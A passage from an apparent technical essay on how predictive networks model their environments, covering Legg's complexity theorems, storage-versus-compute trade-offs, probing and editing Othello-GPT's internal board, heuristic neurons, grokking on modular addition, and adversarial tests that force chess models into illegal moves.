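So a sufficiently powerful predictor must be long. Suppose p learns every sequence with a complexity of n bits or less. It doesn't learn ω, so ω has a complexity above n. But the complexity of ω is less than K(p) + c, so K(p) is greater than n − c. For example, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must have a complexity of at least about a million bits.

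Legg also proved that slightly more than n bits are enough. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of n bits or fewer that print endless sequences. It runs all the programs within that limit side by side until h of them have printed enough symbols, then copies one whose output matches the observations. When n is 1,000, storing h takes at most about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

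These bits record a single number rather than facts about particular domains. The predictor uses that number to decide when to stop waiting for programs that will never print anything more. The theorem therefore supports the stored-knowledge view less than it may seem to. In another theorem, Legg proved that mathematics cannot identify predictors this powerful beyond a certain complexity, which he put at around 1,000 bits. He concluded that work on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

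### What the theorems imply for real environments

The sequences that only a long predictor can learn are very slow to compute. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After n observations, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It then finds the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the observations, and predicts the symbol that program prints next.

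For the hundredth symbol, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take a computer running a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. Any environment that a computer can simulate at a reasonable speed needs far fewer steps than this, so Legg's theorems do not rule out a short program that learns it.

But the short predictor would be useless in practice. After a hundred observations it might need 2²⁰² steps to make one guess, and it could make many mistakes before it settled on the right program. Legg also noted that his argument still works for measures of complexity that include computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation. Every fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is nearly as easy to compute as the predictor's own guesses. This matters in a guessing game against an opponent who can work out the predictor's next guess, but much less in predicting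 the weather, which doesn't depend on the forecast.

The theorems are about predictors that must succeed on *every* sequence up to some complexity. People and AI systems encounter only a small and unusual selection of these, and the theorems don't show how long a predictor must be to do well on that selection.

### One procedure for many domains

Suppose a system has to make predictions in N domains. It could store a separate model of s bits for each domain. Or it could store one shared procedure of g bits, plus the d bits that each domain still needs. The totals are

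separate models: Ns

shared procedure: g + Nd.

If d is less than s, the shared procedure gives a smaller total once N exceeds g/(s − d). The domain bits together outnumber the procedure's bits once N exceeds g/d. The table uses invented values of 1 million bits for s, 10 million for g and 200,000 for d.

| Domains | Separate models (bits) | Shared procedure plus domain bits | Procedure's share of the shared total |
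|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 million | 11 million | 91% |
| 13 | 13 million | 12.6 million | 79% |
| 50 | 50 million | 20 million | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 million | 210 million | 5% |

With five domains, the shared procedure takes up more space than it saves. It starts to save space overall at thirteen. With a thousand, it reduces the total number of bits by 79%, but about 95% of the remaining bits concern particular domains. The general-procedure view and the stored-knowledge view could therefore both describe this system correctly, the first by citing the saving and the second by citing the bits that remain.

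The result depends heavily on d. If each domain needed only 1,000 bits, the total for a thousand domains would be 11 million bits, and the procedure would make up 91% of it. Even an accurate measurement of how much a language model stores would not show how much of that is the procedure and how much is specific to the domains.

A fair count must also include errors. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a standard method called a two-part code, which gives a model H of data x a cost of

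L(H) − log₂ P(x|H).

L(H) is the length of the model, and L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the model's predictions. A system can save space by leaving out a domain's facts, but its predictions in that domain will be worse until it learns them.

*Learning Internal Representations* (1995) has a similar formula for the number of examples a learner needs. If n tasks can use the same internal representation of their inputs, learning them together takes roughly a + b/n examples per task, compared with a + b when each is learned separately. Here a is the number of examples needed to learn what is specific to a task, and b is the number needed to learn the shared representation. If a is 10 and b is 1,000, a hundred tasks need about 20 examples each when learned together and 1,010 when learned separately, ignoring constant factors.

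The related paper *Learning Model Bias* suggests that people may learn faces this way, because they can recognize a new face after seeing it once. But a representation that helps with every face may not help with chemistry. So if all the tasks come from one domain, a large shared part can also be domain knowledge.

### The trade between storage and computing time

Description length doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would be short and would play perfectly, but it would take far too long to make its first move. Even when a calculation is feasible, storing the result can save time. If an answer takes an hour to work out and a second to look up, a system that needs it a thousand times would take a thousand hours to recalculate it each time, but less than an hour and twenty minutes if it stored the answer after the first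 calculation.

A measure called Kt complexity counts both length and time:

Kt(x) = min{length(p) + log₂ t(p, x)},

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to produce x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. A 500-bit program that takes 2⁶⁰ steps has a cost of 560, while a 540-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ steps has a cost of 550. The longer program is therefore the better choice.

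Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, used this idea to modify Solomonoff's predictor. They divided each program's weight by its running time, which gave a predictor that a computer can run. On a sequence that follows a fixed rule and is quick to compute, the predictor's errors grow only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But even though it favors fast programs, the only running time they could guarantee for it in general was doubly exponential, which is far too slow to be practical.

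Finzi and colleagues set a time limit and estimate the length of the best program that runs within it. AlphaZero shows why that program can be long. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both short, but thousands of hours of computation turn them into megabytes of weights. A short program could reproduce those weights given enough time, but a player with one minute to move needs them already stored.

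Their experiments use a row of cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbors. These three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. The researchers trained networks to predict the row after 48 steps under three different rules. The networks learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, which produces both random-looking and regular behavior, they kept improving, but slowly. Rules of the same length can therefore leave a learner with very different amounts to learn.

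A further experiment with rule 54 compared networks that had to give the final row directly with networks that could write out the rows in between. With limited computing power, the direct networks did better. At first, the estimated length of what they had learned grew with computing power, probably because they were learning more about the moving patterns that the rule produces and how these collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step networks did better and the estimated length dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule over and over.

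Finzi and colleagues inferred these strategies from the networks' errors and estimated description lengths; they did not identify the mechanisms inside the networks. They expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where more computing power usually lets a network find more structure. But the experiment suggests that a long list of regularities can be the best available model of an environment with an eight-bit law if the predictor doesn't have time to apply the law.

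Transformers have a similar limit. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, which rules out many simple algorithms that would generalize well. A transformer may therefore learn many local rules because they are fast to compute, even if its environment follows a simple law.

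## Board positions inside models trained on game moves

Researchers can use the board game Othello to check what a predictor with limited computing time learns. Its rules are short, and they can calculate the true state of the board after any sequence of moves, then compare it with the state they find inside a trained network.

### Othello-GPT

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start on the central squares, and black moves first. A player must place each new disc so that it traps an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A player with no such move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

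If black opens on C5, for example, the white disc on D5 lies between two black discs and turns black. A list of moves records only "C5". D5 may change color many more times without appearing in the list, so finding its color requires replaying the game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square outside the four in the center. Nothing in its input shows that the squares form a grid or that discs have colors. The team trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

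After training on the random games, the network's most probable next move was illegal in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. The championship version, which was trained on far fewer games, had an error rate of 5.17%. To find out whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%. Its training data may have included some of the test boards, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but it did not include the test move lists.

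These figures count only the network's top choice. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves. It was low for most of a game but reached 7.1% by move 58.

### Reading the board with a probe

After each layer, Othello-GPT holds 512 numbers that summarize the game so far. Li and colleagues recorded these numbers for many positions and calculated the true board for each one. Without changing the network's weights, they trained probes to predict from the numbers whether a given square was empty, black or white, then tested the probes on positions they had held back.

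A linear probe computes

p(x) = softmax(Wx),

where x is the list of 512 numbers and W is a table of learned weights. This gives one total for each of the three possible states, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities. These probes did badly. They were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% error of the same probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks themselves, were wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

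A nonlinear probe can do calculations of its own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, not Othello-GPT, computed the board. The comparison with the untrained network partly addresses this concern. That network's activations also carry some information about the moves, but the same kind of probe could not turn it into a board.

### Changing the board inside the network

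Even if the board position can be read from the network's activations, the network might not use it to make predictions. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations and checking whether the predictions changed accordingly.

Suppose a square holds a white disc. The researchers choose a target board B′ that is identical except that this disc is black, which changes the set of legal moves. They then adjust the activations by gradient descent:

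x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′ and α sets the size of the step. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the probe's weights stay fixed while the activations change. The researchers repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth onward. In one case they examined, the layer after the first edit had restored the disc's original color, probably because each layer looks back at the earlier, unedited moves. As *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* points out, editing a single layer also had some effect, but a weaker one.

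After an edit to Othello-GPT's internal board, the network's N most probable moves should match the N legal moves on the edited board. Each illegal move among them and each legal move left out counts as an error. Over 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, measured against the same target boards. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the network cannot have memorized legal moves for boards that never occur. The internal board therefore helps produce the network's predictions.

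### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because Othello-GPT codes a disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, rather than by its colour. When they trained linear probes to classify squares as mine, theirs or empty, accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

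A little arithmetic shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then the disc's color is

c = m × p,

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add its inputs in any proportions, but it cannot multiply them. Even if the activations contain both m and p exactly, the probe can recover m and not c.

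The coding also makes the network's task easier, because the network predicts moves for both players and the same rule applies to each. A legal move is to an empty square at one end of a line of "theirs" that has "mine" at the other end. If the network coded discs as black and white, it would need two versions of this rule.

Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to edit the network's internal board. To change a disc from the opponent's to the current player's, they added a fixed vector to the activations at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02. Such a simple edit is unlikely to produce these results by itself, so they are stronger evidence than the original results that the network uses its internal board.

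The network also showed some signs of using other methods. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, and this grew more common toward the end. But editing the internal board in late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network may use shortcuts alongside the board.

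### Seven language models

Othello-GPT is a single small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models of different sizes and designs, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on all the random games, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of the results were illegal.

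The researchers trained each model twice, once from scratch and once after it had learned language. With 20,000 random games, six of the seven models made more errors if they had learned language first. So learning to predict text did not help the models learn this game from a modest amount of data, and may have hindered them. The general-procedure view would lead us to expect it to help, although weights that suit English may be a poor starting point for a vocabulary of squares.

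Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether different models represent the game in similar ways. They used a linear map to convert one model's activations into another's, and found that the mapped activations were 69% to 97% similar. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide. But the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games chose illegal moves in 24% to 38% of positions. These models might be similar because they all represent which squares are full, but not the colors of the pieces.

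### How much of the board follows from the moves alone

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how much of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this for Othello by training predictors that had no access to the network. Their inputs recorded which squares players had filled, who had filled each one and how many moves ago, but not which discs had flipped. After black opens at C5, for example, the inputs don't show that D5 has turned black.

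These predictors classified about 80% of squares correctly, whereas guessing without any knowledge of the game gives 46%. Garg calls the 80% the floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board completely. The gap between them, which Garg calls the headroom, is the part of the board that depends on flips. A probe's share of it is

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

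The linear probe for black and white was 74% accurate, which gives a U of −0.30. It did worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. A nonlinear probe for the same labels was 89% accurate and recovered 45% of the headroom. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was 99% accurate and recovered 92% of the headroom.

The middle figure partly reflects how little data Garg used to train the probes. The original nonlinear probes were right about 98.3% of squares, which would be roughly 91% of the headroom on the same scale. The headroom also depends on the choice of floor, since a predictor using a rough rule for flips would score above 80% and leave less of it. Still, the mine-and-theirs result holds up under a demanding test. Othello-GPT computes most of the flips' effects and stores the result in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

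### Simpler rules, harder edits

If a network learns the board because the board is useful for prediction, changing the rules should change what it learns. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same transformer design, with about 25 million parameters, on standard Othello and three simpler games. In the first, players may place a disc anywhere next to one of their own color, and flips happen only about an eighth as often. The second uses the same placement rule without flips. The third uses Othello's usual placement rule without flips, so every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order.

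They tried three ways of editing the board. Two used probes. One of these made the smallest change to the activations that gave a linear probe the desired reading, and the other was the gradient method from the original study. For the third, they trained a separate network, which they call an inverse map, to take a board and produce the activations that normally accompany it. They then replaced the activations at one layer with the network's output.

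To score an edit, they measured how far the new prediction was from the correct one for the old board (d_old) and for the edited board (d_new), and calculated

edit index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new).

The index is −1 if the prediction still matches the old board and +1 if it matches the edited one. At +0.82, the prediction is about ten times closer to the edited board than to the old one. The table also gives readability, the share of errors a linear probe removes compared with always guessing each square's most common state.

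| Game | Readable from the moves | Readable from the network | Linear-probe edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

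Probes could read the board in every game, but the edits worked less well as the rules became simpler. In the last game, no edit had any real effect, and a probe could read the board perfectly even from an untrained network, so the probe's accuracy there reflects the game rather than what the network learned.

Edits that created impossible boards succeeded in standard Othello, so impossibility alone does not explain the failed edits. Without flips, the number of moves fixes how many discs of each color there are, so recoloring one disc always produces a board that no game could reach. Edits still succeeded in the game with adjacent placement and no flips, with an index of +0.86, when the researchers fitted the inverse map to a single point in the game. That map worked at nearby moves by the same player but failed at moves by the other. The network therefore has a usable representation of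 the board in this game, but no single code for it works throughout the game.

In standard Othello, the network seems to work out the board position by its fourth or fifth layer and then calculate legal moves from it. When Brodjian and colleagues prevented the last two layers from attending to earlier moves, the predictions hardly got worse. Doing the same to the fifth layer and all later layers worsened the predictions much more.

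### Moving discs

The same study included a continuous environment called Rayworld. An observer at a fixed point watches two discs move in straight lines at constant speed. Each frame is a row of 128 pixels, one for each ray of sight, and each pixel records the brightness of the nearest disc along its ray. A disc covers more rays when it is closer, so the frame shows distance only indirectly. Eight numbers describe the state, two for each disc's position and two for its velocity.

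A transformer trained to predict the next frame did so almost as well as possible, and a linear probe could read the state with a skill of 0.87. The researchers then tried to move one disc with two probe-based edits, but both failed, with indexes of −0.10 and −0.16. After the linear edit, the probe could read exactly the new position, but the predicted frame barely changed, so the edit had left what the model used for prediction mostly intact.

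The inverse map, which calculated activations directly from the eight numbers, reached +0.59. It succeeded in every version of Rayworld tested. Averaging the activations from the ten most similar states in its training data gave only +0.33, so the map was not just retrieving training examples.

Brodjian and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network seems to predict frames. It appears to shift the last few frames along and refine the result into a picture of the next one, without working out where the discs are in two dimensions. A rough version of the next frame is already visible after the third layer. The inverse map works because it writes part of this picture. Consistent with this, the gradient edits improved when the researchers trained probes to identify groups of positions that look the same to the observer, rather than exact coordinates.

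Even after a successful edit, the prediction had mostly returned to the disc's old path one frame later, because a transformer uses all the earlier frames and those still showed the old path. The edit persisted only when the researchers rewrote the earlier frames to match it. A conventional simulator doesn't require rewriting earlier frames because it keeps its state from one step to the next.

### Causal states

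To explain when a network will learn the state that a human programmer would choose, Brodjian and colleagues use an idea from computational mechanics, which studies how much of its past a process needs to carry forward. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same *causal state* if

P(future | h, u) = P(future | h′, u) for every u,

where u is any sequence of later inputs from outside, such as camera movements. The causal state is therefore the least a predictor must remember to predict as well as possible. It can contain less than the programmer's state, but never more.

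In standard Othello, a predictor can discard the order of the moves but not the colors of the discs. But in the game with standard placement and no flips, each square always receives the same color, so a predictor needs to track only which squares are full. Its training contains no examples of what happens when a disc has the other color, so it is not surprising that recoloring a disc had no effect.

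The idea explains less about the game with adjacent placement and no flips, where colors still affect which moves are legal. Perhaps the network has little need to gather the colors in one place, because the move that placed a disc already shows which player placed it. This explanation fits another result, in which the inverse map's index rose to +0.40 when the researchers edited the activations at the move that placed the disc as well as at the current move.

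In Rayworld, a predictor with a fixed viewpoint needs only enough information to predict what will be visible from that point. Brodjian and colleagues reasoned that if the observer's next position were unknown, a predictor would have to store more information about the discs' actual positions. They trained a network that had to summarize the past before it received the next viewpoint. With frames of eight rays, the index for linear-probe edits rose from +0.21 to +0.55, and for gradient edits from −0.07 to +0.42. The gain was smaller with 128 rays, and it vanished when the network could access the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, as expected from the theory.

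This experiment is good evidence for the theory, because the researchers used the theory to choose a change and the change had the expected effect. But they tested only one type of network at one depth, and other designs might behave differently. If the theory is right, a bigger network would not necessarily learn a more faithful state. The networks they tested already predicted nearly as well as possible, so remembering more would hardly have improved their predictions.

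### Why a learned board favors neither view

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict can build and use a model of the environment that produced its data, without being given a description of that environment. But this is evidence about a finished world model, so it is compatible with world modeling being either a general skill or accumulated knowledge of particular domains.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models and so understand the world to some extent. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network uses a model of its own domain, but not that this shows an ability to acquire models of other domains. Gradient descent produced Othello-GPT's model of the board during training on 20 million games. The trained network's vocabulary is only 60 squares, and none of these experiments tested whether it could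 learn anything else. Even the network that Chawla and colleagues built was trained only on several variants of Othello, which are a small family of games.

Finding a board inside the network doesn't show whether the network computes it with one rule for flips or many local rules. Knowing that would be better evidence of how compact its knowledge is. The results from the simpler games and Rayworld also make it risky to generalize from Othello. The Othello network built an editable board because flips make the board both necessary for prediction and hard to read off the moves. Ordinary text may meet both conditions for some subjects but not others, so a language model could track the pieces in a chess game but handle a description of a kitchen quite differently.

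## Whether the board is computed by one rule or by many local ones

A short program can track an Othello board with a single rule for flipping discs that works the same way on every square. A network could instead use separate rules for different parts of the board, each with its own exceptions. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with probes, so they have examined individual neurons.

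### A rule about four squares

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and three colleagues took Othello-GPT apart. Their case note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one rule in detail. It concerns A4, a square on the edge of the board, and the next three squares inward, B4, C4 and D4:

If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs".

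This is often correct, because a disc placed on A4 often captures the discs beside it, which then belong to the opponent of the player about to move.

The researchers found the rule by looking for a square whose reading changed between layers. Early in one game, a probe gave C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs" after the first layer, and correctly read it as "theirs" after the second. They traced part of this change to one neuron in the second layer, which activates when a first-layer neuron signals a move to A4. Another first-layer neuron suppresses the second-layer neuron if B4 is empty. The rule explained only 20% to 25% of the change in C4's reading. Two other neurons that push several of the same squares toward "theirs" also contributed.

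Unlike the real rule, this one doesn't check whether the line ends in a disc of the player who moved to A4. In 13 of 50 games, a move to A4 left B4 or C4 either empty or held by the player about to move. The neuron correctly stayed inactive in the six games where one of these squares was empty, but it fired wrongly in the other seven. Later layers had corrected the reading in all seven by the end of the fifth. In one of these games, B4 and C4 still read as "theirs" after the third layer, were uncertain after the fourth and were right after the fifth.

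The neuron covers only this line of squares, so the network needs other neurons for other lines. Lin and colleagues also saw the readings of many squares rise and fall over the first five layers, as would happen if the network added up many rules that are usually right. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned many independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a single short algorithm.

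### Neurons that detect legal moves

The network also has to turn its board into a list of legal moves. A line of L squares has (L − 1)(L − 2) possible patterns of discs that make a move legal, which adds up to 1,036 across all the rows, columns and diagonals.

Lin and colleagues tested whether individual neurons detect these patterns. They treated each neuron as a classifier that answers yes when its activation passes a threshold, and scored it with a measure called F1:

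F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of a neuron's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of boards containing a pattern that the neuron detects. A neuron with perfect precision that missed half of those boards would score only 0.67. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 at detecting a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such single-move neurons in the fifth to seventh layers alone covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Counting all neurons and accepting scores above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

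To test whether the network uses these neurons, researchers switched them off, a method called ablation. Ablating a neuron in layers four to seven lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%, so those neurons normally lower it. They may be evening out the probabilities, since the network learned from games in which every legal move was equally likely. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps with prediction because some moves, such as corners, are never legal in the first few turns.

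### Finding the rules automatically

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how active the neuron would be from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, at most four in a row. The questions could be about the contents of any square, the last move and the discs it flipped. For example, a tree might check whether E2 is empty and then whether D1 is "theirs". In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or about 45%.

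When the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons. They also chose two patterns that make the same move legal and removed only the neurons for one of them. Outside the middle sixteen squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions that depended on that pattern and in 0.76% of positions that depended on the other. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions something else kept the move's probability from falling that far.

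The unexplained half of the layer may still be orderly. A decision tree that tests only four conditions can miss a rule that has five. Zhang (2026) extracted rules from combinations of neurons and found that the main obstacle was a lack of suitable terms to describe 13% to 20% of them. Singh and colleagues mention later work that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. These circuits do not fit the picture of separate local rules.

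### Eight layers and sixty moves

One reply to the finding is that there may be no better method available to a transformer. A person replays a game by updating the board after each move, so the board after move 30 depends on the board after move 29. A transformer processes the moves in parallel, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. If the third layer completes the board after move 29, the fourth layer is the earliest that can complete the board after move 30. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) that each such update pushes the state into a deeper layer until no layers are left.

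Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and games last up to sixty moves, so no single component can do all the flipping, because it would need its own earlier results as input. The network has to work from partly computed boards, and rules that are usually right are a sensible way to do that.

Some problems do not require a network to apply updates one at a time. If it can combine the effects of two moves into one, it can reduce sixty moves to thirty, then fifteen, and reach a single effect in six rounds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) cites proofs that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for many problems of this kind. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that tracking a chessboard is among the hardest problems that circuits of this depth can solve.

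Othello may be less suited to this shortcut. The chess move e2e4 moves whatever is on e2 to e4, so two chess moves usually combine into a simple rearrangement. The effect of an Othello move depends on the surrounding discs, so a summary of two moves would have to cover many possible boards. Mozer and colleagues add that proving a shallow solution exists doesn't show that training can find it.

Walker and Lyons (2026) partly test this in *Chess-World-Model*. They trained four kinds of network on 10 million human chess games to output the complete state after every move. One was a transformer, and the other three were recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from each move to the next. At about 3 million and 8 million parameters, the recurrent networks did much better than the transformer, as the argument about depth predicts. But at the largest size, about 40 million, every network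 was at least 99.95% accurate on human games and only 96.6% to 99.0% accurate on random games of the same length. One of the recurrent networks fell from 98.7% to 61.2% when the random games ran to their full length. Limited depth therefore isn't the whole explanation, since networks that can update a board move by move also failed to learn rules that hold in every legal game.

### Many checks from one description

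Another reply is that any algorithm looks like a mass of local checks once it runs in parallel. Adding two binary numbers by hand, for example, means working from right to left and carrying a 1 whenever a column adds up to two or more. A circuit can work out all the carries at once. Column i receives a carry if, for some column j to its right,

a(j) = b(j) = 1, and a(k) = 1 or b(k) = 1 for every column k between j and i,

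where a and b are the digits of the two numbers. In 011 + 001, the first column from the right has two 1s and the second has one, so the third receives a carry and the answer is 100.

The circuit has a separate check for each choice of i and j, or 1,830 checks for sixty-digit numbers. A researcher who took it apart would find 1,830 narrow rules, each tied to particular columns, even though a single line generates them all.

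Circuit complexity studies how large and deep a circuit must be to solve a problem. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a problem in general takes a family of circuits, one for each size. Theorists call the family *uniform* if a single program can generate all of them. Otherwise the circuits may have nothing in common, and each might just contain stored answers. If this reply is right, researchers should ask how short a description would generate all of Othello-GPT's rules, rather than how many rules it has.

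The 1,036 patterns for legal moves pass this test easily, because a few lines of code can list them. Finding neurons for most of them is therefore no evidence that the network's knowledge has a long description. The rule about A4 is a harder case, since it is only part of the true rule. Seven other edge squares are equivalent to A4 by symmetry, so comparing the network's rules for all eight would be a good test. A short description could still cover them if the network has the same rule with the same omission at each square, but the description would be much longer if each has its own mixture of checks and mistakes.

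Even if the rules were uniform, only their description would be compact. A short program could generate all the checks, but it would exist only in the researcher's account of the network. Training would still have to set the weights for each check, and those weights would not supply the extra checks needed for a nine-by-nine board, whereas a person who knows how flips work could play on one immediately.

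### Networks that learned one formula

Training can produce a much more unified computation. Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on tables of arithmetic and similar operations in *Grokking* (2022). Some networks went from guessing to perfect accuracy on unseen cases long after they had learned all their training examples, a delayed improvement the researchers called grokking.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon got all of these right and most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the others right too.

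The trained network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. One cosine alone would give some wrong answers almost as high a score, but all five peak together only at the correct answer. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the rest slightly improved its performance.

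The network first memorized its examples and then gradually built the formula alongside them. Its accuracy on new cases jumped only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers. Networks trained without such a penalty did not make this jump.

Researchers later found networks that seemed to do modular addition by different methods, which they named "clock" and "pizza". McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, showed that both methods follow one template. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer belongs to every set. In networks with several layers, the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, whereas a table of answers grows with its square.

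*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a two-layer network comes to use particular frequencies. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and their initial strengths and alignment determine which one training amplifies. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that much of the algorithm is present before a network generalizes. The researchers trained networks on data with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was only 0.40%. They then extracted the phases of the waves from these networks and built idealized versions, which reached 95.8% accuracy. Grokking may therefore sharpen an algorithm a network already has in rough form.

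Modular addition is better suited to a compact solution than Othello is, because a single formula covers every case and the network doesn't have to track a changing state. Lin and colleagues suspect that Othello-GPT is also far larger than its game requires, which leaves room for many heuristics. A smaller network might have to find a simpler solution.

### Forcing illegal moves

A model that has learned the exact rules of a game should never break them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model *sound* if, after every legal sequence of moves, it chooses a legal next move whenever one exists. They trained 24 transformers on chess, using six collections of games and four training methods, and tried to make each model break the rules.

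Their most effective attacker plays white, makes only legal moves, and on each turn picks the move that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The researchers started 1,000 games against each model from openings in its training data. None of the models was sound, and for most of them at least one attacker succeeded almost every time. Against a model trained to predict the next item in 10 million random games, the strongest attacker forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games.

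Even a model that rarely makes illegal moves can make one in a long game. In ordinary tests, the models trained on large collections chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. At that rate, a model that made 75 independent replies would break a rule in about 17% of games. The attacker succeeded far more often than this, so it was finding positions that the model handled badly.

The same attacker succeeded less often against a model trained on 16 million human games, succeeding in under 40% of games, but its success rate rose to 86% after openings of sixty random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity think the model had looked sound because its own strong moves kept the game close to positions in its training data. Cao and colleagues cite a similar result for the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal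 ones, it produced mostly invalid games.

Many of the chess models also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The legality of a chess move doesn't depend on the length of the game in this way, so these models had learned something tied to the move number. Othello-GPT is less reliable after a player has passed, which the list of moves doesn't show. Garg found that its top choice was legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall.

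The boards that probes read from the chess models had little connection with the models' moves. One attacker tried to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible, but even when it forced an illegal move from the model trained on human games, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, editing the internal board changes the predictions. The difference may be partly due to the layer probed, since Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, by which point a network may have finished using it.

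### Signs of a broken rule

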